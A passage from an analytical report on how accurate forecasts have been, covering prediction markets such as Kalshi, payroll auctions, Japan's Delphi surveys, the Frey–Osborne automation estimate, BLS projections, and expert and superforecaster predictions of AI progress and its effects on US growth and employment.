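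Gürkaynak and Wolfers also examined which forecast better matched investors' expectations. In the half hour around each release, stock and bond prices responded to the gap between the released figure and the auction forecast. Once the researchers accounted for that gap, the gap between the figure and the survey forecast explained no more of the price movements. The auction prices also showed little sign of a risk premium or of the predictable errors that researchers find in surveys, and Gürkaynak and Wolfers call them remarkably well calibrated. This is what one would expect if the traders corrected for anchoring.

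The market has since closed. Investors could use it to hedge against a bad payroll report on the morning of its release, but it was not meant to forecast far ahead and could not protect them against a weak economy over a decade.

### The Federal Reserve paper on Kalshi

Kalshi's contracts revived the idea, this time for small investors rather than banks' clients. Anthony Diercks, who led the swaps study, and colleagues conducted the most thorough independent test of these contracts in a 2026 paper. They compared Kalshi's forecasts since 2022 with the Bloomberg consensus on inflation and unemployment, and with federal funds futures, a long-established market, on the Fed's interest rate. The table gives the mean absolute errors, in percentage points, of forecasts from the day of the release or decision. The mean, median and mode (the most likely outcome) of Kalshi's price distribution are each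 treated as a separate forecast.

| Outcome | Consensus or futures | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Kalshi's clearest success is headline inflation. Its median forecast had a 22% smaller error than the Bloomberg consensus, though the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Its mean forecast had a root mean squared error of 0.080, against 0.100 for the consensus, and that difference is significant at the 5% level. But the paper makes 18 such comparisons with Bloomberg, covering three statistics, three Kalshi forecasts and two measures of error. Three of them are significant at the 10% level or better, and chance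 alone would produce about two.

The methods are about equally accurate in forecasting unemployment. The government publishes the rate in tenths of a point, so a difference of 0.002 points in average error equals one extra miss of a tenth of a point in 50 months.

The inflation errors are all small because headline inflation is the change in prices over 12 months, and 11 of those months' figures are already public when the last one arrives. That is why similar economists can miss by 0.08 points on the day of the release and by 1.35 points a year ahead. The unemployment rate also seldom changes by more than one or two tenths of a point from one month to the next. The paper doesn't report the error from repeating the previous month's rate, which would be a useful check on both methods.

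According to Diercks and colleagues, Kalshi's perfect score on interest rates differs from the score for futures because of one meeting. Before the Fed's decision in September 2024, investors were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. Kalshi's prices implied that a half-point cut was more likely, and the Fed cut rates by half a point.

Futures prices give only an average outcome. If investors see a 60% chance of a half-point cut and a 40% chance of a quarter-point cut, the average is 0.4 points, which is sure to be wrong. The most likely outcome, half a point, will be exactly right 60% of the time. Comparing Kalshi's median or mode with the futures price therefore favors Kalshi because they are different statistics. In the like-for-like comparison of the two averages, the mean absolute errors were equal, and Kalshi's root mean squared error was slightly worse, 0.030 against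 0.020.

At longer horizons, Kalshi also appears to be about as accurate as surveys and futures. About 150 days before a Fed meeting, its error was close to that of the New York Fed's survey of market professionals. About 60 days before, its error was slightly smaller than that of futures.

Kalshi has published a much larger advantage, with an average inflation error about 40% below the consensus. The exchange earns fees on trades, and a reputation for accuracy brings it customers. It also chose the period, the statistic and the time of day to compare, so the Fed paper's smaller and less certain figure is the better guide.

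### Do the prices overstate bad news?

The Fed paper also tests whether the whole distribution was calibrated. For each release, it uses the prices to calculate the probability of a figure no higher than the actual one. If the prices are calibrated, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a fifth of them below 0.2.

For core inflation and the Fed's interest rate, releases were spread about evenly across the range of outcomes that the prices implied. For unemployment and headline inflation, too many fell near the bottom of that range. If the prices were calibrated, the probability of so uneven a pattern would be between 3% and 6%, according to the statistical tests. The result was about the same 28 days before the release as on the day.

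Diercks and colleagues take this as some evidence that risk premiums make prices overstate the odds of high inflation and high unemployment, which would happen if traders pay extra for contracts that pay out in hard times. But the sample covers only a few years, in which US unemployment stayed low. If traders were reasonably worried about a recession that didn't arrive, their prices would look too high in the same way. A reader of an unemployment contract should probably adjust the price down a little, but how far is quite uncertain.

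Market prices and professional forecasts differed most on extreme outcomes. In spring 2025, after the US government raised tariffs, Kalshi's prices implied much higher probabilities of inflation above 4% and of a shrinking economy than the Survey of Professional Forecasters did. By the middle of the year, the market's probabilities had fallen and were in line with the survey's, except for inflation above 4%. Small investors may have exaggerated the danger, or professionals may have been overconfident, as they usually are, but one year of data is too little to tell which.

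The market still adds most by giving a distribution of possible outcomes. In early July 2025, Kalshi's prices implied a chance of almost 40% that the US economy would grow by less than 1% over the year. The Blue Chip consensus forecast of 1.4% growth was compatible with this, but it didn't show how likely such weak growth was.

Market prices also respond to news within the day, while the New York Fed's survey comes out about every six weeks. When two Fed governors hinted at lower rates in June 2025, Kalshi's probability of a July cut rose to 25%, then fell after a strong jobs report. Inflation surprises moved the expected interest rate in the direction economists would predict, so traders were following the data. Their forecasts were not necessarily better than those from a survey taken the same morning, and no study here had such a survey for comparison.

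Swanson, Wang and Wu (2025), in *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Macroeconomic Expectations*, also judge Kalshi's forecasts of inflation, unemployment, payrolls and GDP to be as good as or better than those of Blue Chip and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. But they compare mean errors with the sign kept, so misses in opposite directions cancel. The comparison therefore shows that Kalshi's prices weren't too high or too low on average, but not that they were accurate.

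### How much money is behind the prices

Swanson and colleagues obtained data on every trade in Kalshi's five most-traded types of economic contract from July 2021 to January 2025. Each "event" in the table is one data release or Fed meeting, combining the contracts for all its thresholds.

| Contract | Events | Contracts traded per event (average) | Dollars per event (average) | Dollars per event (median) |
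|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funds rate | 36 | 689,241 | $356,179 | $295,773 |
| Consumer prices | 44 | 132,472 | $69,284 | $49,895 |
| GDP growth | 15 | 87,474 | $45,833 | $45,167 |
| Payrolls | 23 | 75,657 | $43,747 | $42,871 |
| Unemployment rate | 43 | 28,962 | $17,692 | $9,617 |

The unemployment rate, probably the statistic that matters most to people worried about AI and jobs, drew the least money. Half of the monthly releases attracted less than $10,000 each, and trading in all 43 came to about $760,000 over the three and a half years. The typical unemployment contract had $48 in trades on days when it traded at all.

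The prices kept up with the Bloomberg consensus even though little money was involved. Forecasting next month's unemployment rate doesn't take much money or private information, since the previous rate and the weekly benefit claims are free to everyone. Traders could also copy the consensus, which is public before the release. They would have no consensus to copy on a question that economists don't already forecast every month.

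Trading is also heaviest near the outcome. Volume in a Fed contract was up to 18 times as high on the day of a Fed announcement as on days without major news, and GDP and payroll contracts trade mostly near settlement. The markets' good record therefore comes from their busiest days and is weaker evidence of their accuracy in the quiet months before.

These figures are already out of date. Diercks and colleagues, counting two kinds of contract on the Fed's decision, put Kalshi's volume for the September 2025 meeting at nearly 100 million, more than 100 times the earlier average. Growth on that scale could make the unemployment and GDP prices more informative, but only if it spreads beyond the Fed contracts, which were already the busiest.

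### The boom of the late 1990s

The closest precedent for an AI boom is the late 1990s, when American firms adopted computers and the internet and productivity growth roughly doubled. GDP grew by more than 4% a year from 1997 to 2000. In early 1997, the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for US lawmakers, had expected growth of about 2% a year over the next decade and a budget deficit every year. In 1998 the government ran its first surplus since 1969.

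The inflation surveys did poorly too. In the forecasts from 1995 to 2002 that Ang and colleagues scored, the professionals' typical error was about 1 percentage point, while inflation typically varied by only 0.8 points around its average. A forecaster who knew only that average in advance would have done better. Missing the productivity boom may have been part of the reason, since faster productivity growth holds down costs.

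Forecasters caught up with the boom just as it was ending. In January 2001 the Budget Office forecast growth of about 3% a year and total surpluses of $5.6 trillion over the coming decade. Growth averaged less than 2%, partly because of the financial crisis. The government also cut taxes and fought two wars, and it ran a deficit every year from 2002. A finance ministry that relied on the official forecasts would have budgeted too cautiously in 1997 and too generously in 2001.

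The market record doesn't show whether traders can foresee such a shift in the growth trend. The auctions settled within a day or two, and the Kalshi contracts in these studies cover the next few releases, the next few Fed meetings or growth in the current year. No one in 1997 traded contracts on average growth over ten years, so nobody knows whether traders would have seen the boom earlier than the economists. The one-year surveys and swaps come closer, but they test whether a forecaster can follow inflation from year to year. A change in the growth trend shows up in such tests only as a run of errors in the same direction.

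Such a run takes years to recognize. Suppose that trend growth rises from 2% to 3%, and that quarterly growth, at an annual rate, typically lands within about 2 points of the trend. After four quarters, the average could still be off by a point through chance alone. It takes 16 quarters for that uncertainty to fall to half a point, at which point the extra growth equals two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. An economist who waited for that evidence would have been wrong for four years, even though waiting was statistically reasonable. The larger increases some people expect from AI would show up sooner. On the same assumptions, an extra 4 points a year would be clear after one quarter, though a strike or a change in inventories can also distort a single quarter.

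Some people saw the 1990s boom early. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that the official statistics were missing a rise in productivity, and he resisted colleagues who wanted to raise interest rates. Later revisions to the data supported him. A median forecast ignores how far such a person's view is from everyone else's, and a panel that scored its members on ordinary years would have had no reason to pick him out. A Delphi study would at least have asked for his reasons, but other dissenters have given plausible reasons for booms that never came.

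## The record on technology and automation forecasts

Researchers can check technology forecasts over much longer periods than economic forecasts. Governments and futurists have published lists of expected inventions since the 1960s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The forecasts' measured accuracy depends on whether scorers require that a technology exist, that it arrive on time or that many people use it. AI affects growth and jobs mainly through widespread use, which these records seldom measure.

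### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has run a national Delphi survey on science and technology about every five years since 1971. Each one lists hundreds of possible developments, such as an HIV vaccine, and asks experts when in the next 30 years each will happen. The forecast is the median year after two rounds. The first five surveys, published between 1971 and 1992, covered 4,320 topics. During the ninth survey, in 2009, the organizers asked 12 expert panels what had become of them. About 70% had come at least partly true, according to Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*

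Most of that 70% came only partly true. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the state of each survey's topics roughly 20 years later:

| Survey published | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
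| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The first column doesn't prove that Japan's experts got worse, because the mix of topics changed. In the 1971 survey, the experts expected 24% of the topics to be realized fairly soon, compared with under 2% in the 1992 survey. The share of topics about widespread use, rather than invention, rose from 19% to 27%. Such topics depend on social conditions as well as engineering, and the panels often rated them "partly realized".

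The experts predicted some developments too early and others too late. In 1992 they expected an HIV vaccine by 2003 and industrial products made with room-temperature superconductors by 2008. They have repeatedly pushed back their forecast for a way to stop cancers from spreading, and the ninth survey put its general clinical use in 2032. But in the sixth survey they predicted that cloning livestock from adult cells would become possible in 2015, and scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo blames the use of the median, which can hide a minority who forecast correctly. Consensus growth forecasts had the same weakness in the 1990s.

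Some topics failed because another technology did the job. The 1992 panel expected a worldwide network of digital telephone lines (ISDN) by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. The panels gave this kind of reason for about 30% of the unrealized topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys. A forecaster can therefore name the wrong technology but still predict the service, which matters more for the economy. The 1971 survey described a worldwide booking system for travel and hotels, though its experts expected it by 1980.

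Nobody has compared the predicted years, the surveys' main product, with the actual ones, because the panels found it hard to say exactly when many developments had happened. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that the second round of questions moved the predicted dates for about 20% of topics two or three years later and brought the experts closer to agreement. Most of those dates haven't arrived, so it is too early to tell whether the change made the forecasts more accurate.

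### Why one study finds 76% and another 14%

Kott and Perconti (2018) had ten senior US Army scientists judge 81 forecasts of military technology for *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The forecasts came from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and nearly all concerned the year 2020. Their average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). By contrast, Fye et al. (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that only 14% of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38% to 39% of shorter-range ones.

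Much of the gap probably comes from differences in scoring. Fye et al. counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti accepted a technology if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. A technology that arrived in 2001 counted as much as one that arrived in 2020. Their score can therefore reveal forecasts that were too optimistic, but not forecasts that expected a technology later than it arrived.

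Kott and Perconti scored the Army forecasts harshly in one respect, because they removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became a flat prediction. But they also dropped vague statements and scored only technologies that somebody had predicted. They call the restriction to predicted technologies the most profound limitation of their study. It is a serious limitation for economists too, because a panel from 1985 could score well on its own list without having foreseen the web.

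Fye et al. found that forecasts with the wrong date were as likely to be too early as too late. They also found that forecasts based on expert judgment were the most likely to come true eventually, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were better at predicting the date. A growth forecast for 2035 has to be right about both whether a technology arrives and when, since a technology that arrives in 2045 adds nothing to output in 2035.

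One small long-range test of Delphi includes predictions of things that would not happen. In 1981 a panel predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would occur by 2011 and that the other nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions were correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

Forecasters have done better on information technology than on other fields. Kott and Perconti's average accuracy score was 0.87 for sensing, computing and communications and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armor, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) found the same pattern in 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were "very likely" to appear by 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of all the forecasts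 good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Albright suggests this is because the steady improvement and falling cost of computers were already visible in 1967. AI also has visible trends, so there is some reason for confidence in forecasts of its capabilities. However, these studies tested whether technologies existed, not their economic effects.

### Experts against trend lines

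Cost forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of inventions, and costs matter directly to the economy because firms adopt a technology when it becomes cheap enough. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from simple statistical models, and checked both against actual 2019 costs.

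The models used two rules. Under Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by the same percentage every time total production doubles. If *c* is cost and *x* is everything produced so far, then

*c* = *c*₀ (*x*/*x*₀)^(−*b*)

where *c*₀ and *x*₀ are the starting values and *b* sets the speed of learning. With *b* = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, so five doublings cut it by two-thirds. Wright's law still needs a forecast of how much people will build, so some of the uncertainty moves from cost to deployment.

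The models' medians were closer to the actual costs than the experts' medians, and the models' ranges included those costs more often. But all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Despite their lower accuracy, the experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and a group of related technologies.

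Later work has tried to use experts for what they know best. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation needed customizing. A formula then turned the ratings into a learning rate based on similar technologies. For three energy technologies with known costs, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is a modest success, since wide ranges can overlap almost anything, but it makes sense to have experts rate the technology and to derive the learning rate from similar technologies. For AI, engineers could judge which office tasks need human checking, and economists could use past technologies to estimate how the need for checking affects adoption.

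Prediction markets have no comparable record on technology. The best-known attempt was SciCast, a science and technology market where people traded with points instead of money. George Mason University ran it with funding from IARPA, which also sponsored the forecasting tournament described earlier. It closed in 2015 after about two years, so it could settle only short-term questions.

### How a workshop produced the 47% figure

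The best-known forecast about automation and jobs is *The Future of Employment*, which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford released in 2013 and published in 2017. They began with a workshop where machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations whose prospects seemed clear. Each occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if it couldn't.

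Frey and Osborne then described every occupation by nine features from a US government database, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it requires. They chose features they thought would be hard to automate. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labeled examples, on the 70 labeled occupations and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 70% made up 47% of US employment.

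Frey and Osborne's classifier extended the workshop's opinions to other occupations, and it could not correct a mistake that the participants shared. The 47% figure included all jobs in an occupation with a 71% estimated probability of automation and none in an occupation at 69%. The workshop's labels concerned what machines could do, while employment also depends on cost, demand and managers' choices. Frey and Osborne gave only a loose date, perhaps a decade or two away, but many readers took the figure as a forecast that almost half of all jobs would disappear.

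Read that way, the forecast has done badly. In *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, Handel (2026) compared it with the modest changes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected for the same period. Employment data for 2010 to 2023 strongly supported the BLS projections. Handel found little sign of mass displacement or of any break with earlier trends. But the data end about a year after ChatGPT appeared, so they are weak evidence about the systems that firms use now.

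Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has held up better than their estimate of the total share of jobs at risk. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) found that from 2019 to 2024, employment was weaker in occupations rated high or moderate risk than in low-risk ones, while wages rose in all three groups. This is some evidence that the scores identified vulnerable jobs. But the pandemic hit restaurants, hotels and shops, where many high-risk jobs are, so automation may explain only part of the difference.

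Broady and colleagues also argue that machines have since overcome many of the obstacles that Frey and Osborne listed. AI systems now write stories, compose music and respond to people's emotions, and robots handle irregular objects much better. Frey and Osborne's 2013 study underestimated the technology, but the popular reading of its result greatly overstated the job losses up to 2023.

Handel had earlier examined, in an article for the BLS, the occupations that writers on automation cite as examples. He found no general acceleration of job losses in them after AI began to improve. One of his explanations is that automation can lower prices so much that demand rises and firms need more workers. Employers also give people new tasks when machines take over old ones. A single job title can cover very different work, so software that prepares tax returns may not affect accountants who do other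 things. A growing population also buys more of most things. Forecasters who count only the tasks that machines can take over omit these factors, so they tend to predict too much job loss.

### Official projections miss in the other direction

The BLS publishes ten-year projections of employment by industry and occupation and later checks them. Its economists combine forecasts of each industry's growth with judgments about how the mix of jobs within it will change. According to the *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024, the economists correctly predicted whether employment would rise or fall for 86% of occupational groups.

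One set of BLS projections got the direction of employment change right for 19 of 22 major occupational groups, or 86%. That is only slightly better than the 82% that predicting growth for every group would have scored, since employment rose in 18 of the 22. For the 2012 to 2022 projections, the BLS puts the share it got right at 77%.

The BLS compares its projections with a tougher benchmark, a naive forecast in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. For major occupational groups, the errors in the BLS's projected employment shares added up to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for the naive forecast. For detailed occupations, the totals were 19.6 and 21.1. The BLS projections therefore had about a sixth less error than the naive forecast for major groups and 7% less for detailed occupations.

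The projections also understated growth. The average occupation grew by 12.9% over the decade, about twice the projected 6.5%. According to the BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation*, there were about 158.6 million nonfarm jobs in 2024, compared with a projected 149.1 million. The BLS attributes the gap partly to the recovery from the 2008–09 recession and the expansion after the pandemic. It also assumes steady growth and full employment in the final year, so its projections can't include a slump or a boom.

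The largest surprise for people worried about automation was in transportation and warehousing, which employs the truck drivers and warehouse staff who often feature in forecasts of job loss. The BLS projected that the sector would have 4.8 million jobs in 2024, and it had 6.7 million. Online shopping surged in the pandemic and probably explains much of the gap. Warehouses added robots in the same years, which fits Handel's point about demand.

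*The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999), a history of methods at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), found that the bureau's projections had captured broad trends fairly well but had not become more accurate over 50 years. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) finds that the projections often get the direction right but have understated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. New technology caused some of the worst misses. For example, the BLS expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%.

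The BLS's projection method works well when change is gradual, as it was in the period Handel's comparison covers. If AI began to change employment quickly, the method's caution would make the BLS late to predict the change, as caution made economists late in the 1990s.

### Forecasts of AI's own progress

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the others experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. They answered 172 questions about risks to humanity and related trends. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. The table shows the average probabilities each group gave to four AI achievements.

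| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low, and the superforecasters' were much further off. But the four results are not independent, because they all depend on how fast language models improved after 2022.

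Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were more accurate only on AI. Their better record on AI may therefore owe as much to their enthusiasm for new technology as to their knowledge.

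Meng and colleagues found the opposite error in energy, where experts mostly overestimated future costs. The maturity of the technologies may explain the difference. But because the errors run in both directions, forecasts can't be fixed with a standard correction such as assuming that technology always arrives sooner than people expect.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, and even the median did not beat the trend formula. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends, which such formulas are well suited to predicting.

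AI researchers have also revised their own timelines. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed them in 2016, 2022 and 2023, most recently in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2016, the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT. As with recession forecasts, most of the revision came after the evidence was obvious.

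The most recent review, the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), covers 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September.

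Todd also scored forecasts of revenue, which are closer to an economic outcome. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion in July. The forecast was clearly too low, but by much less than the one for FrontierMath. Revenue also depends on customers' budgets and habits, which probably change more slowly than what the models can do.

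Revenue is also a poor measure of growth or employment effects. A combined $100 billion is roughly 0.3% of annual US output, and much of it comes from customers abroad. Some of the money pays for work that would not otherwise be done, some replaces spending on other software, and some replaces wages. Investors can use the total, but a labor ministry needs to know how much falls into each category.

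### Does accuracy about AI carry over to jobs?

On Todd's evidence, the leaders of AI companies have been the least wrong about AI's capabilities, but that does not mean they will also be the least wrong about its effects on jobs. One of them, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%.

The history of the 47% figure suggests that knowing more about a technology does not ensure better forecasts of its effect on employment. The specialists at the Oxford workshop knew more about machine learning than the BLS did, and they were right that machines would soon do much more. But the BLS, which projected gradual change from past trends, was closer on employment up to 2023.

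Knowing which jobs AI can do has not reliably helped researchers predict which jobs will grow. Broady and colleagues found that US employment grew between 2019 and 2024 in occupations with high scores from Tomlinson and colleagues (2025). Those scores rate how well AI can help with each occupation's tasks, based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot. In 16 European countries, occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment during the 2010s, according to Economic Policy's *Reports of artificial intelligence ending human labour may be greatly exaggerated*. In Australia, by contrast, jobs in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 5.6% between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth, according to the employment department, DEWR.

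These studies measure exposure differently, and the European one predates today's language models. The Australian data are the most recent of the three and may show an early effect of generative AI. The most exposed occupations were still adding jobs, but about 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly than the least exposed.

Errors in forecasting AI's capabilities and its adoption can also cancel out. Suppose an economist predicted that AI would be able to do 10% of office tasks and that firms would use it for half of those, so that it would do 5% of the work. If AI can actually do 50% of the tasks but firms use it for only a tenth of them, the 5% forecast is exactly right, even though both estimates behind it were off by a factor of five. An engineer who correctly predicted the 50% but also expected firms to use AI for half of those tasks would have forecast 25%.

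The economist was lucky, though, and should not expect to stay right. If firms start to use more of what AI can already do, the 5% forecast will be far too low. People who underestimated AI's capabilities therefore have good reason to revise their employment forecasts. But they can't tell from that error how quickly firms will adopt AI, or whether customers will buy more when prices fall.

AI researchers seem unsure how advances in AI capabilities will affect jobs. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two questions are nearly the same. The 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend about as much on the wording of the question as on knowledge of AI, which makes the researchers'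 forecasts about work hard to rely on.

The 2022 tournament offers a way to test the inference on the same people. So far, participants' accuracy on its short-run questions has not correlated with their views about long-term risks. Some of its questions resolve in 2030, including the labor force participation rate in OECD countries and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services. It will then be possible to check whether the participants who gave the highest probabilities to the AI achievements of 2025 also made the most accurate forecasts about work and output.

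## What expert panels and forecasting tournaments say about AI, growth and jobs

Most economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect AI to become far more capable by 2030. They also expect the US economy to keep growing at about 2.5% a year, close to its recent rate. Other surveys and forecasting sites in 2026 point to growth twice as fast, or to falling employment. The results differ partly because of who answered and partly because of how the organizers asked.

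### Who answered, and for what reward

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3%, finished it. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts (27 in the AI industry and 25 in AI policy). They also recruited 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

The economists who took part were younger, more often male, more often European and less cited than those the team had invited. The team also invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, two of whom took part. To correct for these differences, the researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent so that the group resembled the invitation list. This made the growth forecasts somewhat lower and changed the long-run forecasts of labor force participation more noticeably.

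Weights can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. An economist who spends a working day on questions about AI is probably more interested in the subject than one who ignores the invitation. She may expect more from AI than her colleagues do, or she may have joined to counter what she sees as hype.

The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, for at least five and at most ten hours, and superforecasters earned $60. The organizers also offered prizes of up to $500 for the best written reasons, but nothing for accuracy. Accuracy payments would have been hard to arrange, since half of the main forecasts concern 2050. But unlike a Brier score, a prize for written reasons mainly rewards a well-argued case and doesn't give people a reason to state exactly what they believe.

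Each participant read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030 and gave a probability for each. The table shows the average probabilities and summarizes two of the five areas the descriptions covered.

| Scenario | Software | Robots | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Can unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
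| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people; taxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | Can assist in any home or factory | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, so regulation or slow adoption could delay the economic effects even in the rapid scenario. An ability counts only if AI can match a person's cost and reliability.

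### Growth near its past rate

Participants forecast each economic outcome once taking everything into account, and at least once more assuming a particular scenario comes true. In each cell below, the first figure is the group's median overall forecast and the second is its median forecast assuming rapid progress. Growth is the annual average over five years.

| Group | GDP growth, 2025–29 | GDP growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
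|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.3% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

The overall growth forecasts are higher than most others, though modest beside the recent rate of 2.4%. Karger and colleagues compared them with nine forecasts from government agencies, banks and other institutions. Eight put growth in 2025–29 at 1.9% to 2.1%, and the White House budget office put it at 2.8%. For 2045–49, two official forecasts are 1.3% and 1.6%. Official forecasters expect an aging population to slow the economy, so someone who expects 2.5% growth in the late 2040s is assuming something will offset that.

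Even if AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, less than the 4.06% average of 1951 to 1973. No group's median is close to the 30% growth that some researchers discuss. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would still make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050. In their written reasons, the economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited trade wars, falling immigration and shortages of energy and chips.

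The median economist expects labor force participation to fall by 7 percentage points by 2050, from 62% to 55%, if AI advances rapidly, and by 2.8 points if it advances slowly. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference of 4.2 points to AI. With about 270 million adults in the United States, that is 11 million people, which they round to 10 million "lost jobs". That term is a slight overstatement, because participation also falls when people choose to retire early or stay at home, and some would do so in a richer country.

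The baseline is uncertain too. The Congressional Budget Office expects labor force participation to average 62.1% in the late 2040s, 2.9 points higher than the survey's economists expect if AI progress is slow. That gap is almost 8 million people, and AI explains little of it. The economists seem much more pessimistic than the Budget Office about demographic or other trends, or they expect even slow AI progress to push people out of work.

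Unemployment changes little in these forecasts. With rapid AI progress, the economists expect a rate of 6% in 2050 and the AI experts expect 8%. This implies that most people who lose work would stop looking for it, so a government that tracked only the unemployment rate would miss most of the change.

The economists also expect the typical household to gain much less than the economy as a whole. With rapid AI progress, GDP would more than double by 2050, but median household income would rise only 24% after inflation, from $80,610 in 2023 to about $100,000. Workers' share of output would fall from 55% to 45%, and the richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71% in 2023.

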